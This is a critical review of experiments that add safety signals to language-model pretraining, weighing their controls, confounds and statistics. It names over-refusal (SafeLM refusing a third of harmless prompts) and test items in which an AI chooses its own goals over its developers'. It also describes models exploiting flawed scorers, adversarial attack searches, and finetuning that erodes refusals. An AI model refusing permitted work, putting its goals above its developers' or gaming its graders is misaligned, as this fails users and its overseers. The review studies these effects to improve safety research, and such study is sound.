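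Conditional training may also have been at a disadvantage on HumanEval. In the style test the model could generate a tag before each new line, and in the KL measurement the tags were inserted for it. On HumanEval it received one tag at the start and was blocked from generating more. It therefore had to write most of each program without tags, a format it had seen for only about 1 per cent of lines.

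GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, tests what a model has learned rather than what it writes. The authors fine-tuned each text model on eight of these tasks, meaning that they trained it further on examples of each one. The average scores below are out of 100, with the standard deviation over three restarts of the fine-tuning:

| Objective | Toxicity models | Private-data models |
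|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 72.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.9 |
| Filtering | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.6 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.6 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 ± 0.8 | 72.7 ± 0.4 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 70.1 ± 2.3 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0, and a model without pretraining scored 53.4. On private data, most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. On toxicity, the reward-weighted model was closer to the model without pretraining than to the one with standard pretraining.

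The reward-weighted methods' large deficits on toxicity probably came from a batch size that allowed too few updates, not from the weighting. Both methods made only about a sixteenth as many updates as the baseline. On private data, where the batch sizes matched, the large deficits disappeared.

The reward weighting on toxicity may also have been weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives β = 1 for reward-weighted regression, but the configuration of the released model, *keen_clarke*, has β = 10, which gives a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.9 a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.41. If this model produced the published results, the weighting was very weak for toxicity too, and the experiment provides little evidence about reward weighting on any of the three tasks.

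Methods that suppress unwanted text can also make a model repetitive, so the experiment measured repetition in 2,048 samples from the model trained with each method. Conditional training and, to a lesser extent, filtering reduced the variety of words across samples but added little repetition within them. Unlikelihood training and the reward-weighted methods showed the opposite pattern, and no method caused a severe change.

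### Feedback from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model normally and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using an alternative objective from the start, Korbak and colleagues took their standard models after 50 or 90 per cent of training and switched to each of the five alternative objectives for the remaining tokens. They kept the data and its order the same, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for these runs.

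Conditional training from the start gave lower misalignment scores on all three tasks than switching to it later. On private data, the score was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a switch halfway through training and 0.0023 for a switch at 90 per cent. Conditional training from the start also made models more robust to adversarial prompts on toxicity and private data. On private data, the search for adversarial prompts took ten rounds to raise the fully conditional model's misalignment score to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

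The paper attributes the 0.0023 to fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", which must be an error for 330 million. The last tenth of 3.32 billion tokens is 332 million, and two figure captions give 330 million, while the setup description rounds this to 300 million. Fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens would have doubled the training budget. The paper also calls conditional pretraining two to three times more effective than this short fine-tuning, but the final scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

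All of these late starts used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on existing text, and not reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates its own responses and a reward model scores them. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. In a forum post about the paper, they also said that supervised fine-tuning allowed a closer comparison, since the objectives and data could stay the same. Both reasons make sense for an experiment about timing, but weak results from one attempt at reinforcement learning are not evidence that it can't work, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining with feedback beats RLHF. In the abstract of a later thesis, Korbak claims an advantage only over supervised fine-tuning.

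The researchers expected RLHF to need less data to produce a usable assistant, and suggested that conditional pretraining could reduce how much RLHF a developer needs. When a reader objected that tagging a whole corpus is expensive, the researchers replied that a developer can score a corpus once and reuse the scores in many training runs. They acknowledged that their approach typically needs far more calls to the reward model than RLHF does.

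The authors proposed the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, to explain the benefit of an early start. They cited research in which large models retained their training data even while learning new tasks, but admitted that they had no strong evidence for the hypothesis. Their main comparison can't provide that evidence, because the models that started earlier also received more feedback. A model trained conditionally throughout received ten times as much tagged text as one that switched 90 per cent of the way through training, and that difference could produce the same gap even if the order had no effect.

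The late conditional runs were also at a disadvantage because their models had never seen the two tags. Adding the tags made behaviour and general ability worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is 6 per cent of the longer fine-tuning run and 30 per cent of the shorter one. However, fine-tuning received an unusually large share of the pretraining budget, at 10 or 50 per cent, compared with between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent in earlier work cited in the paper.

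### How fair the comparison was

The basic design was sound. All the models had the same architecture and token budget, and the search over learning rates and batch sizes covered the same values for every combination of task and objective. The baseline was therefore tuned as carefully as the new methods, whereas many comparisons run it with default settings.

The objectives had equal token budgets but differed in how much real text and computation they used. The tags counted towards the budget, so with an average sentence of 25 tokens, conditional training used about 4 per cent less real text than the baseline. But the budget also favoured conditional training by leaving out the computation needed to score the corpus. Detoxify is about as large as the models in the experiment, and training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, so scoring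 the toxicity corpus once took about a third as much computation as a training run. The authors call this amount low compared with pretraining, which is true when the scorer is much smaller than the model.

The authors chose settings in a way that favoured the alternatives to standard pretraining. They tuned the learning rate and batch size on training loss, then chose each method's own settings, such as the cut-off for "good" text, using misalignment scores and KL, the same two measures used in the paper's main results. Standard pretraining has no such settings, so it could not benefit from luck in this way. If five settings of a method differed only by chance, the best would look about 1.2 standard deviations better than average. That is very unlikely to explain a thirteenfold drop in toxicity, but it could change the order of methods that are close together on the frontier.

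Conditional training and filtering also ran at different strengths on the toxicity task. An appendix reports results for both methods at different cut-offs, which is the right check, but the main comparison uses one cut-off for each.

A more serious problem is that the results were graded with the same scorers used in training. This matters little for code style, because pycodestyle comes close to defining what counts as a violation. For toxicity, if Detoxify scores a kind of abuse in the same range as harmless text, that abuse will be about as common among "good" sentences as in the corpus, and the test will miss it too. The adversarial search used the same scorer, so it couldn't reveal the gap either. A second classifier, or human ratings of a few hundred samples per model, would have been an inexpensive check.

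Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit a flawed scorer, but argue that conditional training makes this less likely because it trains the model to imitate text that scores above a threshold, not to maximise the score. They compare this to quantilization, a proposal for safer decision-making in which a system picks from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. The argument is reasonable for extreme exploitation, such as strange text that happens to get a perfect score, but not for ordinary mistakes, because abuse that the classifier misses can still receive the "good" tag.

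The measure of general ability, KL from GPT-3, was instead biased towards standard pretraining because, as the researchers point out, it favours models trained like GPT-3. They report that using InstructGPT as the reference model gave very similar results in earlier experiments. They also chose the GLUE fine-tuning settings using the standard toxicity model and applied them to all the others, which gave the baseline another small advantage. This makes conditional training's good results on LAMBADA and GLUE more convincing.

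General loss on human-written text would have been a simpler measure. The released toxicity corpus, *pile-detoxify* (tomekkorbak), contains 1,949,977 documents, all in the training set, and the released toxicity configurations that list loss-evaluation settings turn that evaluation off during training. Training loss is a poor substitute for comparing filtering with the baseline, because a model trained on the same documents four times can lower its loss by memorising them.

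Each published result appears to rest on a single pretraining run. Korbak's code repository, *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (tomekkorbak, 2023), links to 18 released models, one for each objective and task. The settings for the baseline toxicity model, in *goofy_pasteur* (tomekkorbak), list seed 42, as do those for *hungry_saha* and *keen_clarke*. Tuning required other runs, but these used different settings, and the paper reports no variation between pretraining seeds. Its error bars come from restarting the GLUE fine-tuning or repeating the adversarial search, always on the same pretrained model, so they don't measure how much a second pretraining run would have changed the scores. A second run would probably still show the large toxicity gap, but there is much less reason to trust the finer rankings on private data and code.

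## Experiments that rewrite, tag or time the training data

The 2023 experiment tested small base models, so it couldn't show whether improvements from pretraining last through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Newer experiments have followed models of 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters through that training. They keep next-token prediction as the objective and change the pretraining text by rewriting harmful documents, tagging them or adding new documents. Other language models wrote most of the new text, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

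Several of these experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or prompts that a model goes along with.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They used a language model and a smaller classifier to rate the harmfulness of web documents from 0 to 5, and kept the higher of the two ratings. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

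Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model nearly five times as large as the ones being trained, rephrased the documents rated 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts and other formats. The new versions keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.

Documents rated 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. Llama then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, which make the same points in the form of articles or web pages.

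In the last treatment, the researchers inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random into unsafe text, at about 5 per cent of positions. The model learns to predict the tag, so the probability it gives the tag serves as a running estimate of how unsafe the text is. In conditional training, by contrast, the generating program supplies a "good" tag and the model continues from it.

A decoder called Safe Beam Search uses that estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by one token and retains the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search first checks how likely each candidate's next token is to be a harmfulness tag and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, it drops the first two, even if they are the most probable text. The decoder only compares candidates with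 each other, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful.

All the models then went through instruction tuning that included refusal examples, followed by finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Researchers call this second step benign finetuning because the data contains nothing harmful, although it often weakens a model's refusals. The results below describe the models after both steps.

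| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rephrased documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% | not reported |

Training on only the safest documents made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues explain that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. The difference between the two models was five points, some of which may be due to chance. The result is also consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that filtering reduces toxicity. They measured how often a base model writes abuse unprompted, and a model that rarely does so may still agree to a harmful request.

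In the paper's results, moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 points, the smallest gain of the three text additions, although the paper credits it with the largest. Rephrasing lowered attack success by 10.2 points and refusal dialogues by 8.5. These figures depend on the order of the additions. The moral education texts retell the refusal dialogues, so whichever of the two was added second would probably have looked less useful.

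The benchmark averages show no clear loss of performance, though some of the tests could hardly have detected one. For example, all four models scored 27 to 29 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent.

### The stage of testing changes the verdict

Maini and colleagues tested their models at three points and found that the gap between treatments changed. After pretraining, the standard base model completed 44 per cent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent. After instruction tuning with refusal examples, all the models had attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero. After the mathematics finetuning, the models differed again, and the standard model's rate rose to 38.8 per cent.

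A researcher who tested only after instruction tuning would conclude that the pretraining treatments made no difference. That might be the right conclusion for a company that offers a model only through its own service and never trains it further. Developers who release a model's weights should expect users to finetune it, so the third stage matters more to them.

"Near zero" may also understate the standard model's attack success rate before benign finetuning. The paper reports that this finetuning nearly quadrupled the rate, which would put the earlier figure at about 10 per cent. The base-model figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because the base models received the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, while the tuned models received requests.

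Other evidence suggests that early safety training does not always make models robust to finetuning. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. When they later finetuned the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, attack success on a test of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought every model back to about 2 per cent.

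That remedy takes far fewer resources than treating a pretraining corpus, at least when the developer controls the finetuning. A study that claims robustness to finetuning should therefore include the remedy as a baseline.

### Safety content or a stronger writer?

Llama-3.1-8B was larger than the models trained on its text and had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the improvement in Safety Pretraining may come from imitating a more capable assistant. The refusal dialogues also resemble instruction-tuning data and the requests in the tests, so training on them is partly early post-training.

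A good control would have Llama rewrite the same number of tokens in the same formats without any safety message. Dialogues about cooking, for instance, would teach the chat format and Llama's style but not refusal. A second control would move the refusal dialogues from pretraining to instruction tuning, to test whether they work better when introduced early.

Minder and colleagues ran something close to the first control on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They replaced their moral reflections with summaries in one version and third-person reflections in another. Models trained on either version followed a written set of values about as well as models with standard pretraining, but were slightly harder to provoke into harmful answers. In that experiment, the content and point of view of the added text explain most of the gain in following the values, while almost any of the added text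 gave a little protection against attacks.

They also retested the released Safety Pretraining model, SafeLM. It refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 per cent for their own variants. When they applied their own instruction tuning to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3 per cent of harmless prompts, but attacks on it succeeded more often. Part of the released model's safety therefore came from refusing too readily, or from its particular post-training. Maini and colleagues had found no such over-refusal on a different set of harmless requests.

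Models pretrained with tags also saw some tagged examples in instruction tuning, so their post-training differed from that of the other models. Safe Beam Search also changes decoding in two ways, by replacing random sampling with beam search and by rejecting candidates according to the tag. Running the tagged model with ordinary beam search would separate these effects. The standard model should also be tested with a comparable decoder, using an external harm classifier to reject half of its candidates. If that also lowered its rate to 8 per cent, a developer could get the same benefit without retraining the model.

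To test whether tags must come early, Maini and colleagues added them only during the instruction tuning of a model with standard pretraining. After the mathematics finetuning, attacks on this model succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, nearly four times the 8 per cent for the model with early tags. But the model with early tags apparently also had all the rewritten data. Compared with the same pretraining data without tags, late tags lowered the rate from 38.8 to about 30 per cent, and early tags with the special decoder lowered it from 20.0 to about 8. Early tagging still gives the larger proportional cut, 60 per cent against 23, but much of the nearly fourfold gap comes from the rewritten data.

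### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same treatments and model size to study timing. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The models given the treated mixture switched to it from safe documents after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. The model labelled "100 per cent" trained only on safe documents and never received the treatments.

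The best starting point depended on whether the decoder was Safe Beam Search or top-k sampling, which here draws each token from the ten most likely.

| Test | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

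The last row refers to an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Apart from that test, the earliest start worked best with Safe Beam Search. This makes sense because the decoder needs a reliable tag probability, and an early start gives the model more tagged text to learn from. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers distinguished safe from unsafe text more accurately when the treatments had begun earlier, especially when they included tags.

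With top-k sampling, the model that saw only safe documents was the least safe base model, which supports the earlier result on filtering. None of the four models trained on raw text, so the study can rank them as starting points but can't measure how much any of them improves on standard pretraining.

The ability scores slightly favour an early start:

| Start | Tokens after the treatments begin | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
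|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Most of the difference in the averages comes from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Sam and colleagues attribute the gain to high-quality synthetic text, which would make it a benefit of Llama's writing rather than of early safety training. But the models saw no example questions before this test, so those trained on more dialogues may have scored higher because they were better at answering in the expected form, not because they knew more. In the earlier Safety Pretraining results, the fully treated data gave a slightly lower TriviaQA score than safe documents alone.

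The main weakness of this design, shared by the 2023 timing comparison, is that starting later also means less treated text, as the second column shows. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because more treated text did not consistently make models safer. That doesn't follow, because an intermediate amount of treated text could work best. Their colleagues had already found this pattern with tags, which worked better at 5 per cent of positions than at 3 or 10.

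Minder and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving early and late models the same amount of treated text. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model saw the moral reflections throughout pretraining. Another saw them only in the final phase, when the researchers repeated the documents that the reflections discuss but excluded the repeats from the loss. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, and both had identical post-training.

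The early model did 14 points better on the harder questions about its written values, and chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 points less often. The late model was at least as resistant to attacks. So timing matters when the amount of data is equal, but the better time depends on the behaviour. On the dilemmas, the early model's advantage appeared only when post-training used responses in the same style as the reflections. That advantage was also only about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers attribute the larger model's greater advantage to scale, but with one run at each size, the difference could partly be chance.

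### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model learns how an AI assistant should act from the text about AI in its training corpus. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final phase with higher-quality text.

Their test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between its developers' goals and its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources and 1,503 from textbooks. For each article question, other models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

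The filtered model's training data left out most documents that mention AI, identified by a keyword list, and repeated other documents in their place. Two more models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 per cent synthetic text. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after identical post-training (instruction tuning and training on preferences between pairs of responses).

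| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Added misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Added aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The two models with added text provide a control that Safety Pretraining lacks. Their added documents were of the same kinds and amount, but had opposite effects on the base models' answers to the article questions, depending on what the AI in the documents did. Imitating a stronger writer therefore can't explain the fall from 45 to 9 per cent.

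The explanation is less clear after post-training, when the model with misaligned examples did better than the unfiltered one. It gained more than a third as much as the model with aligned examples on the article questions, and about half as much on the textbook questions. Some of the lasting benefit may come from reading about these dilemmas, whichever action the AI takes. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added misaligned documents only late in training, the post-trained model was worse than the baseline, so familiarity with the subject is not enough by itself.

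The effect of when the aligned documents were added also depended on whether the model was tested before or after post-training. The base model's misalignment rate was 9 per cent when the documents were added throughout, 6 per cent when they were added only in midtraining, and 1 per cent when they were added in a further billion tokens of training at the very end. After post-training, the rates were 13, 24 and 15 per cent respectively. The late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text, so the small advantage of starting early could come from the larger quantity of text.

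A bigger worry is that the added documents closely resemble the test. The textbook questions are new, but the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format about the same kinds of risk. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters instead worked much less well, and the researchers acknowledge that this resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. Testing models on multi-step tasks would show whether the documents change more than multiple-choice answers.

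OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on that question. According to the summary of its results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason in post-training, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

Ordinary training can also reach similar scores on the original questions. OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained without this treatment, chose the misaligned action on 17 per cent of article questions, and on 8 per cent when a prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The rates for the model with aligned examples were 13 per cent without the prompt and 9 per cent with it. OLMo 2 had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests the advantage might shrink against a stronger baseline.

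How much the treatment reduces ability is similarly uncertain. Average ability across seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 per cent, and the score on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 85 to 74. When the researchers added aligned documents to the filtered corpus instead, ARC Easy stayed at 84 but GSM8K dropped from 35 to 24. These losses on different tests look more like variation between runs than a consistent effect, and each model was trained only once.

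### How much further training the effects survive

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models kept roughly the same misalignment rates through another 728 million tokens of finetuning on Python and multiple-choice questions. But after finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and aligned pretraining text did not consistently protect against this.

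Anthropic got a better result with Model Spec Midtraining, which trains a model on synthetic documents about its intended values before alignment finetuning. Adding this step reduced misaligned behaviour compared with finetuning alone at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 finetuning examples. The main comparison used four training seeds, so it is less affected by chance than the single-run studies.

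Baines and colleagues found that even a few contrary examples in the finetuning data can weaken such effects. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about fictional dispatchers who choose ships' crews by a charter of fair rules, not by price. They trained a control model on the same amount of unrelated text. They then finetuned the charter model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

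Replacing 164 of those examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation, however, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a test made up only of questions about its values would have missed the change.

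## Experiments that reward generated text during pretraining

The methods described so far all train a model on existing text, written by people or other language models. In the Meta paper *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own continuations during pretraining and rewarded the ones that a stronger model rated highest. Safety and factuality both improved. How much the reward itself contributed is less clear, because simpler treatments achieved most of the gain in safety, and in two of the three main experiments the model that gave the rewards also graded the results.

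### How Self-Improving Pretraining works

Training cuts each document in two. The prefix is the text before the cut, and the suffix is the next 128 tokens. Up to three kinds of continuation then compete:

- the original suffix
- a rewritten suffix from a post-trained model, called the rewriter
- one or more rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the model in training

A judge scores the candidates. For safety, it labels each continuation safe or unsafe without seeing the prefix. For factuality, it checks the continuation against the original suffix and gives 1 for no false statements, 0.5 for possible ones and 0 for definite ones. For quality, it picks the more coherent of two continuations of the same prefix, and a continuation's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The safety and factuality runs combine their own scores with the quality score.

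Suppose the prefix is an abusive forum thread. The original suffix continues the abuse and scores 0 for safety and 0.6 for quality. One rollout scores 1 and 0.7, and another scores 1 and 0.2. If the two scores are added, the first rollout ranks highest with 1.7 and the original suffix ranks lowest with 0.6.

Tan and colleagues tried two ways of learning from such a ranking. Reward-filtered likelihood training applies ordinary next-token prediction to the winner and ignores the rest. Online direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both the best and the worst candidate. In its standard form, it maximises:

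objective = ln σ(β × [ln(p(best)/p₀(best)) − ln(p(worst)/p₀(worst))])

Here p is the current model's probability for a continuation, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a strength setting, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective increases when the best continuation becomes more probable relative to the worst. "Online" means that the model generates the rollouts as it trains.

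Both methods leave the prefix unchanged, so the model practises writing acceptable text after abusive text, which document filtering doesn't allow.

The rewriter was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to copy safe suffixes exactly and to replace unsafe ones. It needed this training because the original model refused to rewrite unsafe text. The main results below come from runs without the rewriter, in which the judge chose among 16 rollouts, plus the original suffix in the safety run. Adding rewrites to the safety run lowered the safety score slightly, from 91.1 to 88.9.

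### Results with an existing base model

The main experiments started with a Llama model of 1.4 billion parameters that had finished standard pretraining, and trained it for another 2,000 steps, each with 256 prefixes. The quality and factuality runs used SlimPajama, a cleaned web corpus. The safety run used documents selected for offensive language from RedPajama, the less heavily filtered corpus from which SlimPajama was derived.

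| Further training | Quality win rate | Factuality | Safety | Average on eight ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 |
| Next-token prediction, SlimPajama | 49.0 | 44.0 | 76.9 | 46.8 |
| Quality reward, SlimPajama | 86.3 | 43.6 | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| Factuality reward, SlimPajama | 84.0 | 57.6 | 85.1 | 50.5 |
| Next-token prediction, RedPajama | 54.5 | 40.8 | 75.5 | 47.9 |
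| Safety reward, RedPajama | 73.6 | 38.0 | 91.1 | 49.1 |

The quality win rate is how often GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rated a model's continuation above the base model's. All three rewards also raised the benchmark average, so these tests show no alignment tax. The paper doesn't report loss on held-out text, which could still have risen.

Tan and colleagues conclude that optimising for safety does not optimise for factuality, or the reverse. Safety training did lower factuality by 2.8 points compared with next-token prediction on the same corpus, but the second claim needs qualifying, because factuality training raised safety by 8.2 points. Training on quality alone raised safety by 8.0 points, so the quality score included in the factuality reward probably explains the gain.

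The abstract reports a 36.2 per cent relative improvement in factuality "over standard pretraining". That figure compares a score of 57.6 with the 42.3 of the base model without further training. The improvement is 31 per cent over the model that continued with next-token prediction, which scored 44.0.

Neither percentage means that the model makes a third more true statements. Four of the seven scores in the average are win rates against the base model, which gets 50 on them by definition, and the other three are absolute scores. Llama-3.1 8B, a much more capable base model, averages only 26.3, far below a 1.4-billion-parameter model, mainly because it loses most of the pairwise comparisons on one benchmark, HaluEval. The average is therefore a poor guide to what either model knows.

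The 18.5 per cent gain in safety is also measured against the base model, which slightly understates the result because next-token prediction on RedPajama made the model a little less safe. The gain over the model trained that way is 21 per cent. The fall in the share of unsafe text, from 23.1 to 8.9 per cent, is more informative. The average gives little weight to the hardest test, the unsafe half of XSTest's short requests, where the share of safe responses rose only from 39.5 to 49.0 per cent.

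Part of the quality gain may depend on greedy decoding, which every model used in the evaluation. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token and often makes small base models repeat themselves. In the paper's "coherence" test, the judge decides only which text contains less repetition, and the quality-trained model won 87.9 per cent of comparisons. The reward may therefore have mostly taught the model to avoid loops, which sampling with a moderate temperature could also reduce in the base model. Repeating the quality comparison with sampled text would test this. The safety gain doesn't depend on greedy decoding. In a later chapter of the paper, the base model averaged 79.2 over eight sampled continuations and the safety-trained model averaged 94.4.

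In the same chapter, the untrained base model scored 90.2 on safety when it wrote eight continuations and the fine-tuned safety judge picked one. The model with safety training scored 91.1 with a single continuation. On the unsafe XSTest requests, selection scored 81.0 and the trained model scored 49.0. Selection requires extra computation for every response, whereas training is done once. But a developer with enough compute for selection may not need to change pretraining to get a similar average safety score.

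The later chapter also lists higher safety scores for Self-Improving Pretraining than the earlier results do: 92.3 compared with 85.4 for 8 rollouts, and 92.7 compared with 91.1 for 16. The scores may come from separate runs or use a different mix of candidates. Since the two scores for the 8-rollout method differ by 6.9 points, small gaps between the method's variants are weak evidence that one is better.

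### Training from scratch

Tan and colleagues tested whether rewards help more before a model learns unwanted behaviors. They reset the 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights and trained it for 21,000 steps on RedPajama, using either next-token prediction or reward-filtered likelihood training with at most one rollout per prefix.

| Text the model learned from | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
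|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffixes | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten suffixes | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Better of rollout and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Training on the rewrites alone, with no judge choosing between candidates, produced 11.5 of the 12.3 points of improvement in safety. The full method added the other 0.8, which could easily be chance, since the paper reports one run of each kind. For safety, this experiment therefore supports rewriting the data, as Maini and colleagues did, but provides little evidence about the reward.

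The reward made a large difference to quality, but the best variant depended on the prefix. Choosing between a rollout and a rewrite worked better after ordinary text, while choosing between the original and the rewrite worked better after unsafe text.

All these win rates are against the finished Llama base model, so even the best from-scratch model lost about two-thirds of its comparisons. The training was probably very short. If these runs kept the batch size of 256 and learned only from the 128-token suffixes, they trained on about 0.7 billion target tokens, or half a token per parameter, while Korbak and colleagues used 27 tokens per parameter. These results describe the start of pretraining and may not hold for a fully trained model.

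### Safe but meaningless text

The model trained on original suffixes scored higher for safety than the finished Llama model, 85.2 against 76.9, although it lost almost every quality comparison. A more extreme case shows why. As a control, Tan and colleagues continued training the base model on its own rollouts, one per prefix, with no judge to select them. It ended up with the highest safety score of any model in that set of experiments:

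| Further training on RedPajama | Safety | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Rewrites, no judge | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| One unselected rollout | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 29.5 |
| Full method, 16 rollouts | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 49.1 |

This model wrote meaningless sequences of words or symbols. Its average score on the ability benchmarks was slightly below the roughly 32 per cent expected from random guessing.

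The collapse follows from the training signal. A model that trains on its own unselected samples receives no information about which of them are better. On average, the updates even cancel out:

Σ p(text) × (slope of ln p(text)) = slope of Σ p(text) = 0, summed over all possible texts

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Any one batch still moves the model in a random direction, though, and the next rollouts come from the changed model. Nothing in the data corrects these shifts, so the errors can accumulate.

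The safety judge couldn't detect the problem because it received only the continuation and had to decide whether it was safe, and a string of commas is safe. The collapsed model has the best safety score in the experiment, which even puts it on the Pareto frontier.

The paper avoids this problem by reporting quality and ability alongside safety. The share of continuations that are both safe and coherent would be a single measure that is harder to misread, and the collapsed model would score close to zero on it. A less broken model could also gain a few points of safety by becoming vaguer or changing the subject, which would look like progress if only safety were measured.

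### One judge for training and testing

GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards in the quality and factuality runs and then graded the resulting models. The quality evaluation used the same prompt as training. As in the 2023 experiment, a model's scores could therefore improve because its text matched the scorer's preferences, even if the writing was no better.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of training judge matters. With eight rollouts, Tan and colleagues trained one model on rewards from GPT-OSS-120B and another on rewards from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded both. The first model won 84.3 per cent of comparisons with the base model and the second won 72.1 per cent, so the second model's gain over 50 per cent was about two-thirds of the first's. The 12-point difference could arise because GPT-OSS-120B is a better judge or because it was grading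 a model trained on its own rewards. Better judgement probably explains some of it, because the first model also scored slightly higher on the ability benchmarks (51.1 against 49.6), which don't involve a judge.

Factuality improved most on the test that was closest to training. On new SlimPajama text, which GPT-OSS-120B judged with the same prompt as in training, the score rose by about 27 points, from 36.6 to 63.5. On the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which have fixed answers and need no judge, it rose by 5 to 7 points, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. The tests measure different things, so overlap with training may not explain the whole difference.

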